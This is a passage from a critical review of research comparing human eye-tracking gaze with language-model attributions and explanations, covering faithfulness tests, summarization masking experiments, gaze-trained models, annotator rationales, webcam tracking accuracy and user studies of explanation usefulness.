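Adding words in an order based on their frequency did worse than adding them at random. Brandl and colleagues say only that they added tokens "according to token probability", so either common or rare words could have come first. If common words came first, the poor result is unsurprising, since words like "the" and "of" carry little information about a film. If rare words came first, the result is striking, because word rarity had matched gaze on reviews slightly better than attention flow did. A score could then resemble gaze and still be worse than a random order at identifying the words BERT relies on.

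They suggest that sparser scores are more faithful. They measure sparsity by entropy,

H = −Σ p_i log₂ p_i

where p_i is a word's share of the total score. Entropy is low when a few words hold most of the score. It was 1.8 to 3.0 bits for the small networks, compared with 3.4 for gaze and about 3.6 for attention flow.

Sparsity itself can't explain the results, because the test uses only how the scores rank the words. Squaring all the scores and rescaling them would lower the entropy without changing the ranking. Gaze and word frequency also had almost the same entropy on relations (3.38 and 3.39 bits), yet ranking by gaze was among the best methods and ranking by frequency was worse than random. Brandl and colleagues also offer a more convincing explanation, that the small networks had learned only the task, whereas gaze and the pre-trained transformers also reflect language in general.

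### Are models right more often when they match gaze?

Ikhwantri compared gaze with attributions from gradients, integrated gradients (which average the gradient along a path from a blank input to the real one), LIME and attention weights. The models were a transformer and two older types of network, an LSTM and a convolutional network. The models rated reviews, classified relations, picked answers out of a sentence, and answered multiple-choice questions about film plots. LIME was too slow for the two question-answering tasks.

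Ikhwantri measures the mismatch by "saliency distance". Each word gets a share p_i of the total attribution and a share q_i of the total gaze, and the distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between them:

D = Σ p_i ln(p_i / q_i)

Suppose a text has two words, with gaze shares of 0.6 and 0.4. An attribution that gives them 0.2 and 0.8 has a distance of 0.33 from the gaze shares. One that gives each word 0.5 has a distance of only 0.02, although it doesn't distinguish between the words. Since gaze is usually spread over most of a sentence, a nearly flat attribution can score well.

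This seems to have happened when the transformer picked answers out of sentences. Its attention weights were closest to fixation counts, at a distance of 0.34, compared with 0.80 for gradients. But the attention weights were almost the same for words inside the answer (0.061 on average) as for words outside it (0.060). Gradients gave words inside the answer almost three times as much weight as the others (0.135 and 0.048). Readers spread their fixations nearly as evenly as the attention weights, with 0.070 inside the answer and 0.059 outside. Ikhwantri's comparison doesn't include a uniform attribution, which would be a useful baseline.

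Ikhwantri sorts the test items from the smallest distance between attributions and gaze to the largest, to check whether a closer match goes with correct answers. The "saliency distance-performance curve" plots the model's accuracy on the closest 10% of items, then the closest 20%, and so on. In the thesis's ideal example, accuracy falls from 85% on the closest 40% of items to 55% on all of them. A falling curve means the model is right more often when its attributions resemble gaze.

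Only some combinations had falling curves. The table gives a selection of average distances from gaze, measured here by first fixation duration.

| Task | Model and attribution | Distance when correct | Distance when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating reviews | LSTM, LIME | 1.646 | 3.354 |
| Rating reviews | LSTM, gradients | 1.018 | 0.906 |
| Rating reviews | Transformer, gradients | 0.653 | 0.646 |
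| Classifying relations | LSTM, gradients | 1.774 | 2.626 |
| Picking out answers | Transformer, attention | 0.292 | 0.305 |
| Multiple choice | Transformer, attention | 0.399 | 0.321 |

Of the 42 combinations of task, model and attribution, Ikhwantri highlights six in which the distance was significantly smaller for correct answers. If distance and correctness were unrelated, one or two combinations would probably reach significance by chance. The samples were also small. The multiple-choice task had 32 questions, and the review task had 45 sentences, so each step of the curve adds four or five sentences.

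The first two rows are the most revealing because they come from the same kind of model doing the same task. When the LSTM was right, its LIME attributions were much closer to gaze, but its gradient attributions were slightly further away. The link between correct answers and closeness to gaze therefore depends on the attribution method, not just on how the LSTM processes text. The gaze data don't show which method to trust.

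A model can match readers' gaze and still misunderstand the words, as Kou and colleagues found with some of the code models they tested. It can also reach the right answer using words that readers barely glance at.

### Summaries with the most-viewed words removed

Two word-removal experiments on summaries gave conflicting results on whether models depend on the words people look at. Both used BART, a 2019 transformer that processes a whole text and then generates a new one. The eye-tracking data came from people who wrote summaries while software logged their keystrokes.

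In the first experiment, from Ikhwantri's thesis, Ikhwantri added up the fixations over the whole writing period and all participants, then deleted the words with the most fixations. BART then wrote a summary by free decoding, in which the model continues from its own previous words. Ikhwantri measured its quality with ROUGE scores, which count the words and phrases a summary shares with human-written ones.

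On short texts, mostly news, deleting the most-fixated words lowered the scores about as much as deleting the words with the most attention, at least for the first few deletions. On longer texts, deleting words by gaze often lowered the scores at least as much as deleting them by attention. Ikhwantri concludes that gaze picks out words that matter to the model. But deleting whole clauses or sentences from the longer texts, rather than single words, made little difference.

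The second experiment appears in the thesis and in Ikhwantri, Yamada and Tokunaga (2024), *Analyzing Interpretability of Summarization Model with Eye-gaze Information*. It used forced decoding, which is teacher forcing with the human summary as the fixed output. For each word of the summary, the researchers masked the source words its writer had looked at around the time of typing it. This often did less damage than masking words at random, whereas masking by the model's attention did much more. Ikhwantri and colleagues conclude that the models use different words than people do.

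The thesis attributes the conflict to forced decoding, which lets the model rely on the earlier words of the summary instead of the source. This is a weakness, but it can't be the whole explanation, because if the source hardly mattered, masking by attention wouldn't have done so much damage either.

The gaze data also differed between the experiments. The first pooled everybody's fixations over the whole session, but the second used one person's fixations while typing one word. In the largest of the three datasets, people made an average of 658 fixations on a source of about 464 words while writing a summary of about 119 words, or between five and six fixations per summary word. When the researchers masked the "top" 50 words at each step, most of those words must have had no fixations. A fairer comparison would use the same pooled gaze data with both kinds of decoding.

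ROUGE is another difficulty because it measures the quality of a summary, not how much the model's output has changed. In one example from the thesis, deleting the four clauses with the most attention raised the ROUGE-1 score from 0.137 to 0.263. The deletion clearly affected the output, but a reader looking only for falling scores would conclude that the clauses were unimportant. Measuring the probability of the model's original summary would avoid this problem.

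### Models trained on gaze

Other researchers train models on gaze instead of comparing the two. If gaze marks useful words, a model that learns to favour them might perform better.

*EyeTrans* (2024) was the first attempt to improve code summaries by adding programmers' gaze to a transformer. Its successor, *EyeLayer*, reports that EyeTrans improved summaries by up to 6.39%. EyeLayer applies the idea to five larger pre-trained models with up to 4 billion parameters. It inserts a small module partway through the network to predict up to three places in the code where a programmer's attention would concentrate. The module represents each place as a bell curve over the tokens, with its own centre, width and weight. It then adjusts the model's internal representation of each token according to the height of the combined curve at that token.

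The EyeLayer module learns from the fixation counts of 27 developers, while the language model learns to write summaries from a separate collection of Java methods. With EyeLayer, all five models beat the same models fine-tuned on the same summaries without gaze, by up to 13.17% on BLEU-4, a measure of overlap with human-written summaries.

The two collections share no code, so the gain can't come from extra summaries. But the improved models have an extra module as well as gaze data, and the module might help by itself. Researchers could test this by training the module on fixations shuffled between Java methods.

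In *Longer Fixations, More Computation*, Huang, Wan and colleagues (2023) built networks from 12 parallel parts, with more parts active for words that people look at longer. The main text they used had no eye-tracking data, so a separate model predicted the fixation durations. They then replaced those predictions with artificial values. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts the next word, so lower is better.

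| Durations used to control the network | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| None (ordinary LSTM of the same size) | 82.1 |
| Random | 77.3 |
| Random, but always the same for a given word | 76.3 |
| Predicted human fixations | 75.7 |
| Based on word frequency | 74.7 |
| Maximum for every word | 72.9 |
| Learned by the network itself | 70.5 |

Using predicted human fixations improved on the ordinary LSTM by 6.4 points, but using random durations improved on it by 4.8, so three quarters of the gain came from the network's structure. Giving every word the maximum duration worked better than human-like fixations, and so did a simple rule based on word frequency. In a smaller experiment on sentiment, Huang and colleagues used recorded fixations and found no clear benefit. The LSTM's accuracy fell from 85.2% to 83.3%.

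Sarch, Campbell and colleagues (2026) included a shuffled control in their study, *Learning Grounded Reasoning from Human Gaze*. They recorded 7,109 trials in which people read charts, counted objects or searched images. A large model then wrote out reasoning for each trial, linking every step to a point in the image. A smaller vision-language model learned to imitate this reasoning, then underwent reinforcement learning with rewards for correct answers and no further gaze data.

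The versions differed in how the large model used the fixations. It had to explain every fixation, explain a selection of them, or treat them as suggestions, in which case it could add other points. In the controls, it either received no fixations or had to explain fixations from a different trial. The table gives accuracy and gaze alignment. Gaze alignment measures how much better the model's points predict human fixations than a uniform guess does, in bits per fixation. On this measure, one half of the human data scores 1.97 when used to predict the other half.

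| Use of fixations | Accuracy after imitation | Alignment | Accuracy after practice | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.2% | 0.71 | 68.8% | 0.99 |
| All, shuffled between trials | 55.8% | 0.01 | not trained | not trained |
| All | 55.9% | 1.04 | 65.3% | 1.03 |
| Selection | 62.8% | 0.82 | 67.3% | 0.99 |
| Suggestions | 65.3% | 0.84 | 68.8% | 1.15 |

A model that had to explain every fixation reached 55.9% accuracy with real gaze and 55.8% with another person's gaze from a different image, both far below the version without gaze. Using fixations as suggestions gave a 1.1-point lead over no gaze, but the lead disappeared after further training. The experiment did not test shuffled suggestions, so part of that lead could have come from having any list of places to consider.

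Gaze did change where the models pointed. After practice, 84.1% of the points from the version with suggestions were on or near the thing described, compared with 79.8% without gaze. This helps someone check the model's reasoning. But the points are part of the model's answer, like its words, and Sarch and colleagues note that their measure doesn't capture the model's internal attention. A model could point at the right bar of a chart after getting the answer from somewhere else.

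### Why these gains don't validate attributions

If training on gaze improves a model, and a control with shuffled fixations shows that the real fixations were responsible, then fixations contain information useful for the task. This result would not show whether SHAP described the original model correctly, because training on gaze does not require SHAP and produces a different model. Li and colleagues found no link between summary quality and the match between SHAP and gaze, but this does not show whether SHAP was faithful either, because an attribution can be faithful to a good model or a bad one.

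Training also removes most of the value of agreement as evidence. Researchers often train a model to minimize a total such as

L = L_task + λ L_gaze

where L_task penalizes wrong answers, L_gaze penalizes a mismatch between human fixations and some set of scores inside the model, and λ sets the balance. If the scores match gaze afterwards, the training has worked. It would have worked equally well if the scores had no influence on the answers.

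For example, we could give the film-review model that relies on "The plot was" a set of attention weights that don't affect its verdict, and train those weights to match the reader's fixations perfectly. The verdict would still depend on "The plot was", so the weights would be a misleading explanation despite having a correlation of 1 with the fixations. In the earlier Bayes' theorem calculation, agreement would now be almost certain whether or not the attribution is faithful, so the likelihood ratio would be close to 1 and a prior probability of 0.5 would stay at about 0.5.

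If a model trained on gaze also agrees with gaze on new texts and new readers, that shows only that it has learned to imitate gaze in general. Agreement is more informative when gaze wasn't used in training. In Sarch and colleagues' study, training with rewards for correct answers raised the alignment of the version without gaze from 0.71 to 0.99, mostly because its points covered more of the places where people had looked. This suggests that a model can arrive at human-like evidence by itself, at least in what it points to.

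Training a model on gaze adjusts the model and not its SHAP scores directly, so if the scores move closer to gaze, the model's answers may have come to depend more on the words people look at. Researchers could test this by training one copy of a classifier on real fixations and another on shuffled ones, then replacing the most-fixated words with ordinary alternatives and measuring how much each copy's output changes. If one copy's output changes more, a faithful attribution should give those words more weight in that copy. If both respond alike and only the attention weights have moved towards gaze, the training has changed the apparent explanation without changing what the model relies on.

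## Gaze and marked rationales as standards of plausibility

Gaze might be a good standard for what people find relevant, even though it is poor evidence about which words a model depends on. Gaze could replace rationales, the words that annotators mark, if the two agreed closely and rationales were reliable.

### How people mark words

In *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?* (2023), annotators chose a label for each text and then marked the words that supported it. The researchers left out neutral reviews because it is unclear which words would support a neutral label. In *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP*, Chiang and Lee (2022) instead gave annotators the correct label. They used only texts whose label was obvious, so annotators were unlikely to have to justify a label they disagreed with.

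Chiang and Lee hired online workers to mark words in 100 film reviews and 100 common-sense questions. The hiring platform gives each worker an approval rate, the share of their past work that employers accepted. When the minimum rate was 80%, about 17% of the submissions for the questions had no marked words, although the instructions warned that such work would be rejected. A minimum of 95% reduced this to 1.7%, but some workers still marked only the first word or random words.

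Chiang and Lee then picked reliable workers by hand and varied the instructions. The table gives four of the seven versions for film reviews.

| Instruction | Share of words marked | Function words among the marked words |
|---|---|---|
| Mark words whose removal would lower your confidence in the sentiment | 21% | 10% |
| Mark words critical for predicting the sentiment | 29% | 17% |
| Mark words that support the sentiment | 36% | 21% |
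| Mark parts that support the sentiment (with examples of whole phrases) | 45% | 28% |

Annotators agreed with one another most under the removal instruction. Showing them examples changed what they marked but didn't make them agree more.

The wording also affected which attribution method seemed most plausible. Chiang and Lee measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. When annotators extracted the parts "critical for predicting" the sentiment, gradient saliency scored 0.42 and integrated gradients 0.35. Under the removal instruction, gradient saliency still scored 0.42, but integrated gradients rose to 0.47. With only 100 reviews, some of this change could be noise, but a researcher could have concluded that either method was the most plausible, depending on the instruction. *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations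 and Human Rationales in Text Classification* (2024) gives differences in annotators' expertise as another reason why rationales are inconsistent.

Annotators mark words after reaching a decision, so they can leave out words that turned out not to matter. They may also mark words that justify the decision well instead of the ones that persuaded them. Gaze data avoid this second problem, but they include the false leads and rereading involved in finding the answer, as well as the extra time readers spend on long and rare words.

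### Recovering marked answers from gaze

In their 2024 study, Brandl and colleagues tested whether webcam gaze could replace rationales. They used the part of *WebQAmGaze* in which people saw a question, searched a short passage for the answer and pressed a key when they found it. There were 126 participants for English, 51 for Spanish and 19 for German. Depending on the language, passages averaged 80 to 97 words and marked answers 1.6 to 2.9 words.

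Brandl and colleagues treat the correct answer as the rationale, but an answer isn't quite the same as the reason it is correct. For example, one question is which museum department houses a costume collection's works on paper. The rationale includes the department's name but not the words connecting it to those works, which a reader needs in order to know that the answer is right.

The study compares gaze with explanations of four multilingual models: mBERT, the smaller distil-mBERT, and two sizes of XLM-R. All are BERT-type models, much smaller than current chatbots. The study uses five explanation methods, none of which estimates Shapley values: first-layer attention, last-layer attention, attention rollout (which combines attention weights across layers), gradient × input (which multiplies a token's gradient by its vector), and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP).

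Brandl and colleagues use ROC-AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, to measure how well a set of scores picks out the marked words. ROC-AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen marked word has a higher score than a randomly chosen unmarked word, counting ties as half. Perfect separation gives 1, and chance gives 0.5.

Suppose an annotator marks only "dull" in "The plot was surprisingly dull", and a reader spends longer on "dull" than on three of the four unmarked words. Gaze then has a ROC-AUC of 3/4. If the annotator instead marks "surprisingly dull", the ROC-AUC is 1, because the reader spent longer on both marked words than on any of the others.

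| ROC-AUC (invented example) | Only "dull" marked | "surprisingly dull" marked |
|---|---|---|
| Reader's total fixation duration | 0.75 | 1 |
| Attribution scores | 1 | 1 |
| Letter count | 0.63 | 0.92 |

In the real data, mean ROC-AUC for gaze was between 0.59 and 0.73, with the highest scores in German. LRP scored from about 0.67 to 0.96 across models and languages, and the attention-based methods mostly scored below 0.65.

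Gaze could reach such scores without reflecting relevance. Suppose half of the words in a passage are function words, the marked answer contains none of them, and readers look longer at every content word than at any function word. If gaze carried no other information, readers would look longer at a marked word than at all the function words and, on average, half of the other content words, giving a ROC-AUC of about 0.75.

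Answer position can have a similar effect. A reader who looks evenly at everything up to and including the answer and then stops gives the remaining words no gaze time. If the answer comes a fifth of the way through the text, the ROC-AUC is then about 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.9. If the answer comes at the very end, the ROC-AUC is 0.5. Brandl and colleagues found that scores for English fell when the answer came later, and they suggest that readers stopped once they had found it.

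The high LRP scores also result partly from how these models answer, which is by selecting the first and last words of the answer in the passage. An explanation of a model's selection will probably give high scores to the words it selected. Brandl and colleagues excluded cases where the selection overlapped poorly with the correct answer.

One result in *WebQAmGaze* weakens the case for replacing manual marking with gaze. People who answered correctly and people who answered incorrectly did not differ significantly in the share of fixations or reading time they devoted to the answer. Those who answered correctly finished sooner, averaging 23.2 seconds compared with 28.9.

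### Do gaze and rationales rank explanation methods alike?

Even if gaze is a poor substitute for individual rationales, it could still be useful for comparing explanation methods. Brandl and colleagues therefore ranked the five methods for each model and language, once by their match with rationales and once by their match with gaze. The two rankings correlated significantly in 9 of 12 cases, with Spearman correlations from 0.52 to 0.97.

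A correlation of 0.52 across only five ranked items is far from significant, so each of these figures must be based on more than five points, perhaps from ranking the methods separately for each passage. Results for different passages with the same model and methods aren't fully independent, so the significance tests are less convincing than the correlations.

The main difference between the rankings was that first-layer attention ranked higher when judged against gaze than against rationales. Brandl and colleagues connect this with earlier studies in which early-layer attention correlated well with gaze. The scoring rule may also contribute. It goes through the words in order of attribution and compares the accumulated share of attribution with the accumulated share of gaze or marks. The area under the resulting curve is 0.5 if both accumulate at the same rate, and higher if the human share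 accumulates faster.

We can apply this rule to the film review by plotting the human share against the attribution share. The original attribution gives "dull" 74% of the total score, but the reader spent only 25% of the gaze time on it. For comparison, the table includes an almost flat attribution that ranks the words in the opposite order.

| Area under the curve (invented example) | Compared with gaze | Compared with a rationale of "dull" |
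|---|---|---|
| Original attribution | 0.25 | 0.63 |
| Almost flat attribution, opposite order | 0.35 | 0.10 |

The flat attribution scores better against gaze, although it ranks "dull" last. The original scores clearly better against the rationale. If first-layer attention is flatter than the gradient-based scores, it could do well against gaze partly for this reason. Rescaling every method's scores to the same concentration before comparing them would help separate this effect from a real match.

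The study supports using gaze to roughly rank explanation methods by plausibility when rationales are unavailable. Brandl and colleagues conclude that webcam gaze can't yet fully replace good rationales. Even if the gaze-based and rationale-based rankings agreed perfectly, that would be evidence only about plausibility.

### How accurate is webcam gaze?

*WebQAmGaze* used WebGazer, software that uses webcam video to estimate where someone is looking. *Webcam-based eye tracking to detect mind wandering and comprehension errors* (Hutt, Wong and colleagues, 2022) cites an average error of about 4 degrees for WebGazer, compared with less than 1 degree for commercial eye trackers.

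During calibration, participants look at dots on the screen. "WebGazer accuracy" is the percentage of gaze samples that land within 100 pixels of the dot. In Brandl and colleagues' data, it averaged 31% for English, 38% for Spanish and 39% for German. The words were 40 pixels high, and "in" was 48 pixels wide, so an error of 100 pixels can place a fixation on the wrong word or line.

Averaging over readers removes some of this error. *WebQAmGaze* includes nine texts for which another project had recorded gaze with laboratory trackers. For the eight texts with at least six webcam readers, relative fixation durations from the webcam and laboratory recordings correlated at 0.50 to 0.76. Part of this agreement comes from word length, which affects gaze in both kinds of recording, so the webcam data may be less reliable for comparing words of similar length.

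Better tracking seems to help recover the marked answers, but the evidence is mixed. For a subset of the English texts, Brandl and colleagues also recorded 19 unpaid volunteers at home and 10 people in a controlled setting. Both groups had an average WebGazer accuracy above 40%, compared with 24% for paid workers on the same texts. The volunteers also had the highest ROC-AUC, with medians of 0.77 to 0.81, but this may be because they read more carefully. In the main dataset, removing recordings with an accuracy below 20% raised the scores only slightly.

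In the controlled setting, everyone used the same laptop under the same lighting, yet accuracy ranged from 11% to 70%. It averaged 20% for the four people with glasses and 54% for the six without. But when Hutt and colleagues predicted whether people would understand a short story, their predictions were equally accurate for the 66 participants with glasses and the 212 without. They recorded gaze on large areas of the screen rather than on single words, so errors mattered less. Glasses may therefore be a problem mainly for word-by-word measurements, which a comparison with attributions needs.

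### Politeness and sentiment: three sources compared

A better eye tracker doesn't necessarily make gaze match marked rationales more closely. In *A Comparative Study on Textual Saliency of Styles*, De Langis and Kang (2022) used a laboratory eye tracker to compare gaze with annotators' marks and with integrated gradients from a BERT style classifier.

De Langis and Kang had 20 participants read 90 short texts that were polite, impolite, positive or negative. The texts came in blocks of ten, and participants knew which style to expect, but two texts in each block had a different style, such as a rude message among polite ones. De Langis and Kang expected the surprise to make readers look longer at the words responsible for the style. Other participants read the same text in a block where it belonged, so comparing the two groups controls for the length and rarity of its words.

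They divided the texts into small areas, attaching each function word to a neighbouring content word, and called an area salient if its score was above the median. They then measured overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of areas salient in both sources divided by the number salient in at least one. Gaze had an overlap of 0.26 to 0.31 with the annotators' marks and with the model's scores. The overlap of all three was 0.05 to 0.06.

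These overlaps are no larger than chance would produce, although De Langis and Kang suggest that gaze might connect human and machine perspectives. If two sources each select half of the areas at random, on average they share a quarter of the areas and together cover three quarters, so the expected index is 1/3. For three sources it is 1/7, or about 0.14. Tied scores could make the selections smaller and lower these expected values. Most correlations between the scores were also close to zero.

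Annotators marked more adjectives, while readers looked more at verbs and adverbs. In "Thank you for your kind comment", annotators marked "thank you", but readers looked mostly at "your kind comment". Annotators consistently marked "please", which readers didn't reliably look at, perhaps because a familiar word takes little time to read. Readers also spent a long time on names, usernames and film titles.

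An attribution that highlights "please" in a polite request would seem sensible to most people, but it could score poorly against gaze data. For style, at least, gaze seems to be a worse measure of plausibility than asking people which words matter.

### Do human-like explanations help people?

An explanation that meets even a good standard of plausibility may not be useful. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) distinguishes plausibility from utility, or whether an explanation helps people understand a prediction or achieve a goal. Researchers can test utility by asking users to predict what a model will do or detect its errors.

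Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024), in *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, came close to testing gaze-like explanations by using words that people had marked by hand. They asked 136 participants to judge whether answers to questions about short passages were correct. Half of the answers were wrong. Depending on the group, participants saw human highlights, highlights from LRP or integrated gradients, a highlighted answer, a written explanation or no explanation.

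Participants rated the human highlights as more helpful than the machine ones, but those who saw the human highlights didn't judge the answers significantly more accurately. The group shown integrated gradients gave the lowest ratings for helpfulness and trust but had the highest accuracy. Some groups had as few as 15 people, so the order of the groups is uncertain. Across participants, those who trusted the AI more did worse, partly because half of the answers in the study were wrong by design, which favored distrust. The human highlights also accompanied human answers presented as AI output, so they contained no information about a model.

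More recent studies have found a similar trade-off with other explanations. *HoT* (2025) has language models highlight the supporting facts in their answers. Users checked answers nearly 25% faster with the highlights and were more accurate when the model was right, but less accurate when it was wrong. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) found that the more a written explanation convinced users that an answer was correct, the worse those users became at detecting wrong answers. One explanation format was an exception, since users who found it helpful also had the highest accuracy.

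Explanations can also raise confidence without improving predictions much. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people predicted how GPT-4 would answer follow-up questions. Reading its explanations raised their average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but raised their accuracy only from 61.4% to 63.4%.

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) compares attributions put into words with models' own explanations in a similar prediction task. The effects varied with the model, the format and how finely the explanation divided the text. However, a language model made the predictions, not people. In the GPT-4 study, a language-model judge matched people's yes-or-no predictions only about 60% of the time, so it may be a poor substitute for human users.

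*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* directly tested whether faithful highlights help. Its 200 participants predicted how a simulated AI would classify time series, using highlights that overlapped with the true evidence by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. Participants were less accurate at 70% and 55% than at 100%, while the result for 85% was inconclusive. Even with perfect highlights, only some participants predicted well. Participants' ratings of the explanations correlated with their accuracy only when the highlights were fully correct.

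Faithful highlights can fail because users don't know how to interpret them. *Why is "Chicago" Predictive of Deceptive Reviews?* (2025) showed people the words that a model used to detect fake reviews. Without further explanation, participants ignored puzzling words or invented reasons that had nothing to do with the model. When they also saw a description of the language pattern behind the words, they relied on the model more selectively. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), also about fake reviews, most participants disliked word highlighting, and several suggested combining it with a written explanation.

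Replacing a puzzling highlight with a gaze-like one would make it easier to understand but remove information about the model. A test could use the film-review classifier that relies on "The plot was". One group of users would see highlights based on gaze, mostly on "surprisingly" and "dull", and another would see a faithful attribution, with "The plot was" highlighted. Both groups would then predict the model's verdict on "The plot was surprisingly good". The first group would probably expect "positive", while the second would have a reason to expect the model's actual answer, "negative".
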